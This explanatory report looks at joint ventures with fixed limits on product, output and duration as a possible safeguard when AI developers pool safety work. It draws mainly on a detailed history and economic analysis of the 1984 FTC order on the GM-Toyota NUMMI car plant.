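# Joint ventures between AI developers with fixed limits on product, output and duration

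## What is a limited joint venture, and why would AI developers form one?

A limited joint venture is a project that competing firms own or run together, limited to one product, a maximum output and a fixed term. The firms, called its parents, continue to compete with each other outside the venture. The best documented example is the car plant that General Motors and Toyota opened in 1984 under an order of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal agency that enforces competition (antitrust) law. Researchers have proposed that frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, do some of their safety work together. Rivals who cooperate on safety could also start to coordinate on how capable their models become or when they release them. Limits on product, output and duration are one possible safeguard against this.

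### Joint ventures and similar arrangements

American law uses the term "joint venture" loosely. The legal text *Joint Ventures and Other Competitor Collaborations* applies it, in its broadest sense, to any collaboration in which separate firms pool resources to make something or reach a common objective without fully merging. The firms typically share risks and losses. The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act* (2019 compilation), which reduces the antitrust risk of joint research, covers "any group of activities" that two or more persons undertake for purposes such as experimentation or the testing of engineering techniques. The firms need not set up a separate company.

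A merger normally ends competition between the firms permanently. The *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000) explained how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ) distinguished collaborations from mergers. The agencies withdrew the document in December 2024, but it remains useful for understanding the concepts. They treated a collaboration as a merger if it combined the firms' operations in a market where they competed, promised some gain in efficiency, ended all competition between them in that market, and had no sufficiently early end date in its own terms. The usual threshold was ten years, though the agencies could adjust it for factors such as a technology's life cycle. In one example, two oil companies combine their refining and marketing for twelve years, and either may leave on six months' notice. The agencies would probably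 have analysed that as a merger, because twelve years was too long and the right to leave did not count as a fixed end date.

Trade associations pass information between their members and usually make no product. The Frontier Model Forum is close to this type, although it also has a fund for safety research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes it as a go-between for Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A standards body writes rules that firms follow in their own work. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working on one with other large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported hopes for a launch at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, without government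 oversight.

Firms can also make a one-time exchange. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results, but they had no joint project that a contract could cap or end.

### The three limits

In a hypothetical joint venture, three frontier developers agree to build one set of tests for dangerous biological capability, meaning a model's ability to help someone make or spread a pathogen. They may use at most 1,000 AI chips, and the venture ends after 24 months.

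The scope clause limits what a venture may make or study, in this case to biology tests for AI models. It is meant to stop the parent companies from drifting into other subjects once their staff are used to working together. Without it, a team that began by testing models on pathogens could move on to making the models better at biology in general.

An output cap limits how much a venture may produce or how much capacity it may use. In manufacturing, a cap keeps the joint plant from taking over production that the parents would otherwise run separately. This matters because, according to the FTC and DOJ guidelines, parents that must hand over most of their productive capacity may be unable to compete, even if the contract allows them to. A set of tests has no natural unit of output, so the hypothetical venture caps chips instead. Its limit of a thousand chips is meant to be enough to run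 tests but too low to jointly train a frontier model.

The cap has to apply only to the venture. If the three developers agreed to limit the chips in their own data centres, that would be a restriction of output between competitors, which is among the most serious antitrust violations. Even a cap on the venture alone can do harm if the parents depend on what it makes. Under the guidelines, a venture raised less concern if any one parent could increase its output without the others' agreement, which a fixed cap prevents.

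A sunset clause ends the arrangement on a set date or event unless someone renews it. The guidelines said that the shorter a collaboration is, the more likely its parents are to keep competing. They also gave an example of how a harmless rule can become harmful over time. Twenty-five small and mid-size banks form a cash-machine network and bar members from joining any other, so that the network has enough business to start. Ten years later it has 900 member banks and 60 per cent of the machines in one area, and customers complain of steep fees. The rule is the same, but an end date would have obliged the banks to justify it again. According to the guidelines, short terms can also discourage new competitors, because outsiders who expect an anticompetitive agreement to end soon have less to gain by entering the market to undercut it.

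### Some terms from competition law

US courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as per se illegal, meaning illegal regardless of their motives, benefits or actual effects. Price fixing is the standard example, and agreements to restrict output or divide up customers are also per se illegal. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, comparing competition with and without the agreement and weighing any harm against the benefits.

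A restriction that would otherwise be per se illegal can qualify for the rule of reason if it is reasonably necessary to a real joint effort, in which the firms combine assets to do something they could not do separately. In the guidelines' example of an agreement that fails this test, two of the three makers of car carburettors agree that one will design only for even-numbered model years and the other only for odd-numbered ones. This saves them design and tooling costs, but they combine nothing, and carmakers have two suppliers each year instead of three. The agencies would have called the agreement per se illegal even if the firms had named it a "joint venture". By this reasoning, the biology-test venture should get the rule of reason, because its parents pool staff and computing to build something. In Felstead's AI counterpart to the carburettor example, two developers agree that one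 will serve businesses and the other consumers.

Competitively sensitive information is non-public information, such as prices, costs or product plans, that helps rivals coordinate. The guidelines regarded current and future plans as riskier to share than historical data, and figures for a single company as riskier than aggregates. Technical data about threats usually falls outside this category. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) cites a 2014 statement in which the FTC and DOJ said that sharing cyber threat information was highly unlikely to reduce competition, and argues that the same distinction holds for AI. The distinction is harder to maintain in practice than in theory. A list of questions about pathogens is technical, but the date on which a developer wants its next model tested reveals its release schedule. Felstead notes that mere access to a rival's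 unreleased model may let a competitor infer such facts.

Economists and lawyers use the term "spillover" for the spread of cooperation or information from the agreed subject to others. The guidelines warned that collusion could arise in the venture's own market or in any other market where the parents compete. As one precaution, the guidelines mentioned keeping marketing staff out of a research collaboration.

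Authorities can reassure firms in advance by publishing a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which they will not normally object. The 2000 guidelines contained two. One covered collaborations whose parents and venture together held no more than 20 per cent of each affected market. Two parents with 6 per cent each and a venture with 3 per cent would have qualified, but a third parent with 6 per cent would have raised the total to 21 per cent, above the limit. The other covered joint research that faced at least three independent and closely competing research efforts. Felstead doubts that either safe harbour would help frontier developers.

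An exemption is stronger than a safe harbour because it is a statute that takes the conduct outside competition law. Congress passed one in 2015 for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. A safe harbour governs only what the agency will do, so a customer or rival can still sue, but under an exemption there is no violation to sue over. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions against treating exemptions, safe harbours and ordinary guidance as interchangeable, though it adds that courts may find an agency's guidance persuasive.

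### Why pool safety work?

The most obvious reason to form a joint venture is to save money, since three developers that each build biology tests will pay for much of the same work three times. Felstead argues that pooled computing would help smaller developers most, and joint testing could also catch problems that one company's testers habitually miss.

The developers also face many of the same threats. People who want to misuse a model can try several, and a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's. A developer that hears of a competitor's near-miss can check its own models for the same flaw before it causes harm.

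Fear of falling behind is the reason the academic literature stresses most. A developer that spends an extra three months on testing suffers the whole loss from the delay, while much of the benefit goes to others. Each developer may therefore cut its testing even if all would prefer that nobody did. Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* (2021) concludes that cooperation between competing companies is probably necessary for safe development, and examines fourteen forms of it under European law. In a July 2026 statement, senior employees of several developers also described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

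These are arguments about incentives, and nobody has measured how much safety work the race displaces. There is also a case for leaving the developers to compete. Hua and Belfield themselves observe that AI companies compete on responsible development and can suffer commercially if they fall short. If so, a joint test could weaken a useful rivalry by giving all three parents the same result to show and the same blind spots. It would also relieve only part of the competitive pressure. Testing would be cheaper and the results comparable, but a developer that skipped the test would still get to market sooner.

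Outsiders worry that developers will use safety as a cover for limiting competition. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September 2026 that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large developers would use the rules to keep smaller ones out. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of unsigned answers from competition experts, said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to agencies weighing safety benefits against lost competition at all, and doubted that the Supreme Court allows it. Most of the contributors opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance, which suggests that they saw legitimate safety projects worth protecting. Felstead's view of current law is close to theirs. He thinks that courts would probably uphold most joint safety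 work, but that uncertainty deters companies anyway.

### Two opposite forms of capability coordination

Capability coordination is joint conduct that affects how capable the parents' models become or when they release them. It can run in either direction.

In a joint advance, the parents make their models more capable together. This can happen unintentionally. To find out how much a model could help with a dangerous task, testers have to draw out its best performance, and the techniques they learn may be useful for ordinary products. The biology-test venture's engineers would bring that knowledge back to the parents after 24 months, or sooner.

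In a joint restraint, the parents agree to hold back capabilities or releases. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised this possibility on 12 September 2026 in an essay that asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the proposal within hours. Six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and contains no internal documents, so it establishes little about what the companies privately agreed. The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down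 by itself.

Competition regulators and people worried about AI safety tend to rank the two forms in opposite order. The 2000 guidelines listed faster development of new products as a benefit of joint research and a slower pace of research as a possible harm. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast to be safe would call the faster development a harm and the slower pace a benefit. A venture can therefore satisfy one group by doing what the other fears, and some plans would trouble both. For example, OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". That would trouble competition regulators because OpenAI would withdraw its own product, and safety critics because it would make a rival's product more capable.

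The biology-test venture could face either accusation, depending largely on what its parents do with the results. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023) in which developers test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the others pause work on similar models. All of them resume only after an investigation and new precautions. The invented venture covers only the testing. If each parent then decides alone whether to release its model, the parents have not agreed to any restraint. If the contract obliges all three to pause whenever one model fails, Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat it as an agreement to restrict output and condemn it per se. A pause required by law would not violate antitrust law.

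No AI venture with all three limits is publicly known. Felstead's survey of ways developers might collaborate describes none. A private agreement could exist, and even the Frontier Model Forum's members have disclosed little about how they share information. The evidence on whether such limits would work for AI therefore comes by analogy from other industries and from AI arrangements with only some of the limits.

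## What did the 1984 GM-Toyota order limit?

General Motors (GM) and Toyota planned a venture with limits on product, output and duration, and the FTC then made those limits binding. The firms' leaders, Roger Smith and Eiji Toyoda, first met about the project on 1 March 1982, according to Toyota (1984). Four days later, GM closed its factory in Fremont, California, which became the proposed site, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *FTC gives green light to GM, Toyota car-building plan*.

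GM had about 44 per cent of US car sales but had concluded that it did not know how to make small cars efficiently. Toyota wanted to build cars in the United States but worried about suppliers and a unionised workforce. This account comes from Kathryn Fenton, who had advised the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on the case and later joined a law firm that had represented GM. She gave it at a 2004 symposium, transcribed in the FTC's *Price Discrimination, Professions, Joint Ventures, and Exclusionary Conduct*. Toyota could not just ship more cars from Japan, because the Japanese government had limited exports to the United States since 1981 under a "voluntary" restraint.

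GM and Toyota signed a memorandum on 17 February 1983. They would own the new company equally and appoint the same number of directors, and Toyota would choose the president. The plant would make a version of the Sprinter, a small Toyota then on sale only in Japan, and GM would sell it through its own dealers. They planned to make about 200,000 cars a year and to end the venture within twelve years of the start of production.

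The Federal Trade Commission voted 3 to 2 on 22 December 1983 to provisionally accept a consent order. Its *In the Matter of General Motors Corporation and Toyota Motor Corporation* (1983) lists Chairman James Miller, George Douglas and Terry Calvani in favour, and Michael Pertschuk and Patricia Bailey against. After more than a hundred public comments, the same majority made the order final on 11 April 1984.

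The Federal Trade Commission's *In the Matter of General Motors Corporation, et al* (1984) contains the order's final text, along with the complaint, the memorandum and the commissioners' statements. In the complaint, the Commission objected that output would probably grow beyond one production unit and that the firms' plan lacked adequate safeguards against exchanging information the venture did not need.

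### Product, output and duration

The order permitted a single joint venture to make cars derived from the Sprinter for GM. The FTC defined "joint venture" as any entity that GM and Toyota jointly owned, controlled, managed or directed, with or without other partners, and that made or sold new cars. The definition included successor companies, so the firms could not have avoided the limit by opening a second plant under another name. A joint company that only did research would not have counted, but the rules on information would still have applied to GM and Toyota.

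The order did not define "derived". Car models change every few years, and the memorandum already assumed that Toyota might update the joint car when it updated the Sprinter or the closely related Corolla. The scope clause therefore tied the venture to a line of cars rather than one fixed design.

The FTC capped output by limiting the plant's capacity rather than setting a sales quota. The venture could use one "module", a factory with at least body, paint and final assembly operations that could make no more than approximately 250,000 cars a year. The FTC majority explained in the Federal Register (1983) that the module had a nominal capacity of 200,000, which the firms could probably "stretch" to about 250,000.

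The cap applied only to production for GM. The order expressly left the venture free to make additional products for Toyota, so Douglas described the safeguard as a limit on the number of cars available to GM. The firms could also expand the venture, or start another, if the FTC approved in advance.

The sunset clause required the venture to stop making cars twelve years after production began or on 31 December 1997, whichever came first. Production began in December 1984, so the venture would have had to stop in December 1996. After that it could only wind up its affairs, sell its assets and honour its warranties. Unlike the clause on product and output, this one did not mention prior approval, so the firms had to persuade the FTC to change the order itself if they wanted to continue. They did so in 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC Extends GM-Toyota Venture* (1993).

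### What the parents could tell each other

GM and Toyota could never discuss certain non-public information with each other or with the venture. The ban covered current and future prices of their cars and parts, marketing plans for any product, and sales or production forecasts for anything except the joint car. It also covered their costs, apart from the costs of what they supplied to the venture. The rule on prices had an exception for ordinary dealings between supplier and customer, which the plant needed to operate because both parents sold it parts and GM bought its cars.

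GM and Toyota could discuss some subjects only as far as the venture required: the joint car's design, model changes, development and engineering, the forecasts for it, and the costs of the parents' supplies. The Federal Trade Commission added development and engineering after the public comments, and Calvani thought this closed the only remaining channel for collusion. As worded, the addition covered only work on the joint car, and the outright bans did not mention engineering, so neither list covered engineering work on the parents' other cars.

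Manufacturing methods are also missing from both lists. This fits the majority's view that the venture's most important benefit was GM's chance to learn Toyota's methods, which they hoped GM would use in its other plants. An AI agreement that copied the 1984 lists would therefore do little to keep techniques for testing from reaching the parents' ordinary products.

The firms had to keep all correspondence on subjects they could discuss only under certain conditions. They also had to log every meeting and conversation on those subjects, anywhere in the world, recording the date, the place, the participants' names and positions, and a summary. They had to keep these records for six years and show them to the FTC on request. They did not have to log price discussions between supplier and customer.

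Every year, managers responsible for the venture had to sign a statement that they had read and understood the order and intended to comply. Each parent also had to file a yearly compliance report. The order's prohibitions would have lasted until five years after the venture stopped making or selling cars.

### Why the majority capped output

The majority feared that GM would come to rely on Toyota for its small cars. GM expected to need more than 200,000 of the joint cars a year, and the memorandum left any capacity beyond the first module to "a separate study". If the plant grew until it met all of GM's needs, GM would have little reason to build a competing small car of its own, and total output could fall. The majority argued in the Federal Register that a single module would not come close to meeting GM's needs, so GM would have to get the rest of its small cars elsewhere.

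In the biology-test example, the counterpart to this cap would be a budget small enough that each developer still needed testers of its own.

The majority also expected the venture to increase the supply of small cars despite Japan's export restraint, and to make them more cheaply than GM could through its immediate alternatives. They thought collusion was unlikely because cars differ in quality and appearance, makers have different costs, and demand rises and falls with the economy, all of which would make it hard for rivals to agree on prices and keep to the agreement.

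They gave little weight to market concentration because the venture was small compared with the remaining competition between its parents. Bailey disagreed. The usual measure of concentration, the Herfindahl index, is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares, so four equal firms would score 2,500. The FTC staff's figures ranged from 1,262 for subcompact cars by value to 2,413 for all cars by number sold, and Bailey concluded that the market was at least moderately concentrated. She thought the partnership called for especially strict scrutiny because GM led prices among American makers and Toyota among Japanese importers.

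### Would the cap protect competition?

Pertschuk (1983), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pertschuk*, called it ironic to cap output when the central problem was that competitors might collaborate to reduce it. He argued that Toyota had a strong incentive to restrain GM's output and raise GM's prices because the export restraint already limited Toyota's own sales. By that reasoning, a cap on the joint plant's output could have helped Toyota.

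The majority wanted to protect the small cars that GM would make or buy outside the venture, while Pertschuk focused on the venture's own cars. The majority's reasoning holds only if GM made up the difference with cars from outside the venture, which the order did not require. Miller wrote that GM would meet its remaining needs "from other sources", which could have included imports from Isuzu, a Japanese carmaker in which GM owned a substantial stake.

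GM's own forecast also weakened the majority's case. According to Bailey's dissent, GM expected the joint car to take sales mainly from other GM and Toyota models, especially GM's small Chevette, and to add nothing to the industry's total. On that forecast, even one module would displace cars that the parents would otherwise have sold in competition. The FTC's economists found GM's assumption "somewhat puzzling" and replaced it with their own models, which showed an increase in output. Nobody could check either estimate before the plant opened, but Bailey pointed out that if the economists were right, the cap restricted the benefit they had identified.

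Pertschuk also asked why GM needed Toyota when it could learn from a smaller Japanese partner. He accused the FTC's staff of contradicting themselves by treating Toyota's methods as special enough to justify this partnership while saying that Ford and Chrysler could learn Japanese methods elsewhere, for example from Mitsubishi. The majority replied that their investigation had found Toyota a far superior source, and that GM could learn the small but important details only by working with Toyota every day for several years. Bailey doubted that anyone could measure the value of this learning. She noted that wage differences accounted for 40 per cent of the Japanese cost advantage of about $2,000 a car.

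### How much did the order add?

Pertschuk complained that the settlement only required the firms to follow their own illegal agreement. Smith, GM's chairman, did not seem to find it burdensome. He told *The New York Times* that if the order gave the FTC "some comfort" and secured the deal, "then it's O.K." A comparison of the order with the firms' agreement partly supports Pertschuk.

| Subject | Memorandum, February 1983 | Order, April 1984 |
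|---|---|---|
| Product | A version of the Toyota Sprinter | Cars for GM derived from the Sprinter; no other joint car venture without FTC approval |
| Output | About 200,000 cars a year, with a separate study of further capacity | One module of up to about 250,000 cars a year; more only with FTC approval |
| End date | Twelve years after production starts | The same, or 31 December 1997 if earlier |
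| Prices and marketing | Each firm prices and markets its cars independently | A ban on discussing marketing plans, and on discussing prices except as supplier and customer |
| Design of the joint car | Toyota decides and consults GM on appearance | Discussion only where the venture requires it |
| Records | No provision | Logs, six-year retention, signed statements and yearly reports |

Bailey considered the new cap on output the only term that changed the firms' obligations, but the order also required record-keeping that had no equivalent in the memorandum. GM and Toyota also now needed the FTC's consent to change the terms, whereas they could have changed a private agreement whenever both wished.

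The firms had offered to adopt voluntary guidelines on information. The majority accepted that the offer was sincere but refused to rely on it, because intentions can change and the guidelines had no reporting or enforcement.

Pertschuk also objected that the FTC had ended the statutory waiting period early, which let the firms complete their transaction while the public was still commenting on the order. According to Toyota's chronology, the firms received notice on 13 February 1984 and completed the procedures for establishing the company by 22 February, five days before the comment period closed. Pertschuk believed this left the FTC no real chance of a preliminary injunction if it then decided to reject the settlement.

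### Could records prevent collusion?

In the final dissent that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published with the order, Pertschuk argued that GM and Toyota could not build a car together without sharing sensitive information. They had to discuss its design, costs and production plans, and the order let them. He therefore expected the logs to fill filing cabinets with accounts of exchanges that reduced competition but broke no rule. He also expected the written summaries to be carefully condensed and some casual conversations to go unrecorded. Miller thought the records would let the FTC detect problems in time to prevent harm.

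Bailey called the exception for "necessary" and "legitimate" exchanges a significant loophole, because the firms would be the first to decide what those words meant. She gave an example from the negotiations, when Toyota suggested how the joint car's retail price should differ from the Corolla's and GM acted on the suggestions. FTC staff wrote that GM conceded such discussions were forbidden, and that this was just the one example they knew of. GM's lawyer said the firms had used the information only to choose suitable options for the car.

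The final order would have prohibited that conversation, so the episode does not show a gap in its wording. But it suggests that people negotiating over a shared product can end up discussing forbidden subjects without outsiders noticing, which weakens any safeguard that depends on the participants' own records.

Bailey thought that even the permitted exchanges would reveal too much. The majority estimated that Toyota would make about half of the components by value in the first year, while she put the share at well over half. She expected GM to hear of improvements long before the public did. Carmakers use many of the same features across their range, so if GM learned that Toyota could make a much lighter engine, it would also learn something about Toyota's other cars. The twelve-year term covered two complete model cycles, which would give GM repeated chances to learn such things. She thought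 the FTC could not solve this problem however well it drafted the order.

### The pricing formula

The order did not change the venture's pricing formula. For the first model year, the formula required the plant to charge GM 8 to 11 per cent less than dealers paid for a comparable Corolla.

In later years an index would adjust the price. It tracked wholesale prices of the ten best-selling subcompacts, with a weight of 30 per cent on the Corolla and 70 per cent on the others combined:

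new price = old price × (1 + 0.3*c* + 0.7*r*)

Here *c* is the proportional change in the Corolla's price and *r* is the average change for the other models. If the Corolla rose by 10 per cent and the others stayed the same, GM would pay 3 per cent more for the joint car. If every maker matched the rise, GM would pay 10 per cent more.

Bailey objected to the incentives the formula gave Toyota. A cut in the Corolla's price would also reduce what GM paid for the joint car, and with it Toyota's share of the venture's profit. If GM bought 200,000 cars at $5,400 each, a 1 per cent cut in the Corolla's price would lower the venture's revenue by about $3.2 million a year, and Toyota would bear half of the loss. A price rise would have the opposite effect. Bailey expected other makers to follow the two price leaders in raising prices, which would raise the index again. One of Toyota's lawyers had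 used the word "lockstep" to describe the formula's probable effect on prices.

The director of the FTC's competition bureau dismissed the likely increases as too small to matter. Bailey replied that the change in incentives mattered more than the size of the increases. She favoured an alternative proposed by Steven Salop, an economist consulting for Chrysler, which would link the price to an index of costs outside Toyota's control. Chrysler already had two contracts of this kind for engines.

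The majority defended the formula in the Federal Register, arguing that the firms had to agree on a price somehow and that a formula reduced the need for yearly talks. It did so only partly. The venture still had to estimate the value of new equipment on each car, taking the parents' opinions into account, before comparing prices. It also had to negotiate with GM whenever the formula gave a result far from market conditions.

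### Chrysler's lawsuit

Chrysler sued GM and Toyota in Washington in January 1984, before the final order, and asked the court to block the venture, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Chrysler files court suit to stop GM-Toyota deal*. Law professor Roger Schechter had told the newspaper the previous December that he saw a good probability that the courts would disagree with the FTC.

Many of Chrysler's allegations resembled arguments in the dissents. It claimed that without the venture GM would have had to market its own subcompact or design a new one, that the pricing formula would discourage competition, and that the firms had been sharing product and price information since December 1981. Chrysler also argued that if Toyota spared GM the expense of developing a subcompact, GM could spend the money on strengthening its position in large cars. By Chrysler's figures, GM had about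 70 per cent of the market for large cars and 15 per cent of the subcompact market.

The defendants answered that Chrysler was complaining about tougher competition. US antitrust law does not compensate a company merely because a rival has a better or cheaper product; the harm must come from whatever makes the rival's conduct unlawful. Hogan (1984), in *Chrysler Corp. v. General Motors Corp*, nevertheless refused on 29 May to dismiss the case. Chrysler wanted an injunction, not damages, so it had to show only a threat of injury, and the judge had to assume at that stage that its allegations were true. The ruling did not decide whether the venture was legal, but it meant the FTC's approval had not protected the firms from a private suit.

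The parties settled in April 1985, shortly before the trial. GM had planned to keep its managers at Fremont for the venture's full twelve years, but agreed to withdraw them within eight, which it said was long enough to learn what it needed. It also promised to order no more than 250,000 cars a year, a limit the FTC had already imposed. Neither side paid the other, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chrysler Drops Suit on GM-Toyota Venture*.

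No court therefore ruled on whether the limits were sufficient. Bailey had predicted that other American carmakers would copy the venture by joining with foreign partners. When the settlement became public, Chrysler's chairman, Lee Iacocca, was leaving for Japan, where he was likely to announce a joint venture with Mitsubishi to build cars in the United States.

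## Did the GM-Toyota limits work?

GM and Toyota appear to have kept to the limits while those were in force. The FTC removed all of them in October 1993, three years before the plant would have had to stop making cars, so the end date never took effect. It is much harder to tell whether the other limits protected competition, because the American car market changed so much in the same years.

Forecasts in 1983 varied widely. The Congressional Research Service (1983) thought, based on measures of market concentration, that the venture might reduce competition in subcompacts. At a hearing after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gave provisional approval, a commentator called it "a safe bet" that in 20 years GM's cars would have no special connection to the United States, nor Toyota's to Japan. Kathryn Fenton recalled this prediction at the FTC's 2004 symposium. She also said that FTC staff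 had spent more than 20,000 hours over 15 months on the review and had written over 1,300 pages of recommendations, with help from outside consultants such as the economist John Kwoka.

### Measuring a partial merger

The ordinary Herfindahl index does not suit joint ventures, because counting the venture as an independent competitor understates the parents' influence, while treating the parents as one firm overstates it. Bresnahan and Salop (1986) proposed a modified index in *Quantifying the competitive effects of production joint ventures*. Salop was the economist who had consulted for Chrysler.

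The method uses a standard economic model in which each firm decides how many cars to make, taking its rivals' output as given. If a firm makes fewer cars, the price rises and it earns more on each car it still sells, so a firm with a large market share has more reason to limit production. A parent that owns half of a venture has a further reason to limit its own production, because it also earns half of the extra profit on the venture's cars. A parent that controls the venture has a reason to limit the venture's production too, because the venture's cars compete with its own.

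For a venture that GM and Toyota own equally, the calculation is:

modified index = *H* + ½*v*(*g* + *t*) + *C*

Here *H* is the ordinary index with the venture counted as a separate firm, *v* is the venture's percentage market share, and *g* and *t* are GM's and Toyota's shares outside it. The last term, *C*, depends on who sets the venture's output.

Commissioner Bailey's dissent put GM's share of subcompact sales at 14.41 per cent and Toyota's at 16.06 per cent. If the two had merged their subcompact businesses, the ordinary index would have risen by 2 × 14.41 × 16.06, or about 463 points. A venture's effect depends on its size, and the table assumes that the venture has 5 per cent of the market and that the parents' own shares stay the same.

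| Who sets the venture's output | *C* | Points added to *H* |
|---|---|---|
| Managers who care only about the venture's profit | 0 | 76 |
| GM | 2*vg* | 220 |
| Both parents, to maximise their combined profit | *v*(*g* + *t*) | 229 |
| Toyota | 2*vt* | 237 |

Toyota's row has a 2 because Toyota keeps all the profit on its own cars but only half the profit on the joint ones, so it gives a dollar lost on a Corolla twice the weight of a dollar gained by the venture. If Toyota had full control but owned only a quarter of the venture, it would give its own losses four times the weight, and the addition would be about 395 points. If it had full control and owned three quarters, the addition would be about 185 points. On this measure, full control combined with a small stake does the most harm.

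WardsAuto, a trade publication, described the plant as a 50/50 venture that Toyota ran. The last row is therefore probably the closest to what happened, though GM decided how many of the joint cars to order and what to charge for them.

The calculation also supports an output cap. Every term added to *H* contains *v*, so a venture with 10 per cent of the market would add twice as much as one with 5 per cent. If Toyota controlled the larger venture, it would add about 474 points, slightly more than the merger would. But *v* includes every car the venture makes, whereas the FTC capped only the cars for GM.

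In the model, firms' average profit margin, as a fraction of the price, equals the index divided by 10,000 and then by the elasticity of demand. The elasticity measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If it were 2, an extra 237 points on the index would raise the average margin by about 1.2 per cent of the price, or $64 on a $5,400 car.

This measures incentives and does not predict the price of a Corolla. It leaves out the cost savings the FTC majority relied on and the risk of collusion, which was the reason for the rules on information. The new plant could also have lowered *H* by taking sales from large firms. If the joint car mostly replaced the parents' own models, as GM expected, *g* and *t* would have fallen too.

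### Output and the cap

In March 1982 GM's chairman, Roger Smith, originally proposed a large venture that would make 200,000 to 400,000 cars a year, according to Toyota's *Joint Venture with GM*, part of its official history. GM was already buying small cars from Isuzu and Suzuki, but not enough of them. The new company, New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), reached full production in 1986.

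GM took far fewer cars than the order allowed. In its decision (Federal Register, 1993), the FTC accepted that GM had built more than 9 million cars in its three main families of smaller models in the United States between 1985 and 1992. This was more than ten times what NUMMI had made for GM. NUMMI must therefore have made fewer than a million cars for GM, an average of less than about 125,000 a year, or half the cap of about 250,000. Production could have come closer to the cap in some years.

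By 1993 the plant as a whole was supplying more than 300,000 vehicles a year, according to the parent companies, including Corollas and compact pickup trucks for Toyota. Total output therefore grew beyond 250,000 vehicles a year while the order was in force, but this did not break the order, which left production for Toyota uncapped. An AI agreement with the same gap might cap the computing that a joint team uses for one parent but set no limit on its work for another.

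For GM, the plant made first the Chevrolet Nova and then the Geo Prizm, both of which the scope clause allowed. GM believed that the order's rules on information prevented it from telling NUMMI that it planned to replace the Nova name. NUMMI therefore bought tooling that only the Nova could use, and later had to scrap it.

GM and Toyota gave the FTC other examples of such problems. NUMMI could not save money by buying parts jointly with Toyota, because the two firms could not share the necessary price information. GM also said that it once had a chance to sell cars to a fleet buyer but could not tell NUMMI about it, and so could not persuade NUMMI to lower its price. If GM's account is right, the rule blocked a discount, although it was meant to prevent higher prices.

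The firms gave these examples while asking the FTC to lift the rules, so they had reason to emphasise the burdens. Still, those burdens would have arisen only if employees were following the rules, at least on those occasions.

### What GM and Toyota learned

The FTC majority had approved the venture largely so that GM could learn Toyota's methods. GM learned them slowly. It told the FTC in 1993 that it had at first taken a "piece-meal approach". It did not begin to understand that each element of Toyota's system depended on the others until 1989 or 1990, about five years after production started. By its own account, GM was still the highest-cost car producer in North America.

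Fenton said in 2004 that GM had called the experience invaluable, for example to its Saturn small-car division. She had links to both the FTC and GM, so she was not a neutral judge. When the plant closed, Quality Magazine wrote that the venture had made GM a stronger competitor, but that GM had never made full use of what it learned, perhaps because of its corporate culture and poor labour relations.

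Toyota probably gained more than GM. Some of its staff had opposed the venture. The production divisions disliked revealing their methods, and the sales divisions worried about supplying a leading model to a competitor. But Toyota wanted to learn how to build cars in the United States without investing much. It later opened its own plants in Georgetown, Kentucky, and Cambridge, Ontario. In a comment to the FTC, Toyota said Georgetown and Fremont had built almost 60 per cent of the Toyota-brand vehicles it sold in the United States in 1996.

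In *The Unilateral Incentives for Technology Transfers*, Creane and Konishi ask why Toyota, the most efficient carmaker, would help GM, its largest rival, become efficient. In their model, sharing know-how can be profitable if it makes the market so competitive that high-cost firms leave or new ones stay out, which they call "predation by proxy". This theoretical result does not establish that Toyota had this motive. If such predation occurred, buyers could benefit from lower prices at first but have fewer sellers to choose from later. The order's limits on product, output and duration would do little to prevent this harm, because it comes from the knowledge that one parent takes from the venture.

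Hogan (1999), then a GM group vice president, gave a simpler explanation in *The General Motors-Toyota Joint Venture*: GM worked with competitors because it was "neither big enough nor smart enough" to do everything alone. By then, alliances were so common that a trade publisher's yearly map of the links between carmakers was known as the "spider chart".

### Why the FTC removed the limits

GM, Toyota and NUMMI asked the FTC on 28 June 1993 to cancel the order. The Los Angeles Times' *GM, Toyota Ask to Extend Joint Venture* (1993) reported that the request surprised some analysts, who had expected Toyota to buy out its struggling partner. A takeover could have worsened trade tensions between Japan and the United States, and one analyst called the request "a politically correct move on Toyota's part". A NUMMI executive said only that continuing the venture made more business sense.

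Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, the firms had to show that changes in law or fact had made the order unnecessary, unfair or harmful to competition. The FTC could also amend an order in the public interest. It called the firms' burden "not a light one", because the public benefits when settled cases stay settled. The FTC received 17 public comments this time, all supporting the firms, whereas the comments in 1984 had been about evenly split.

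Most of the firms' evidence was about the market.

| | 1984 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| GM's share of US car sales | 44.4% | 34.6% |
| Toyota's share of US car sales | 5.4% | 9.3% |
| Subcompact models on sale | 16 | 42 |
| Compact models on sale | 14 | 20 |
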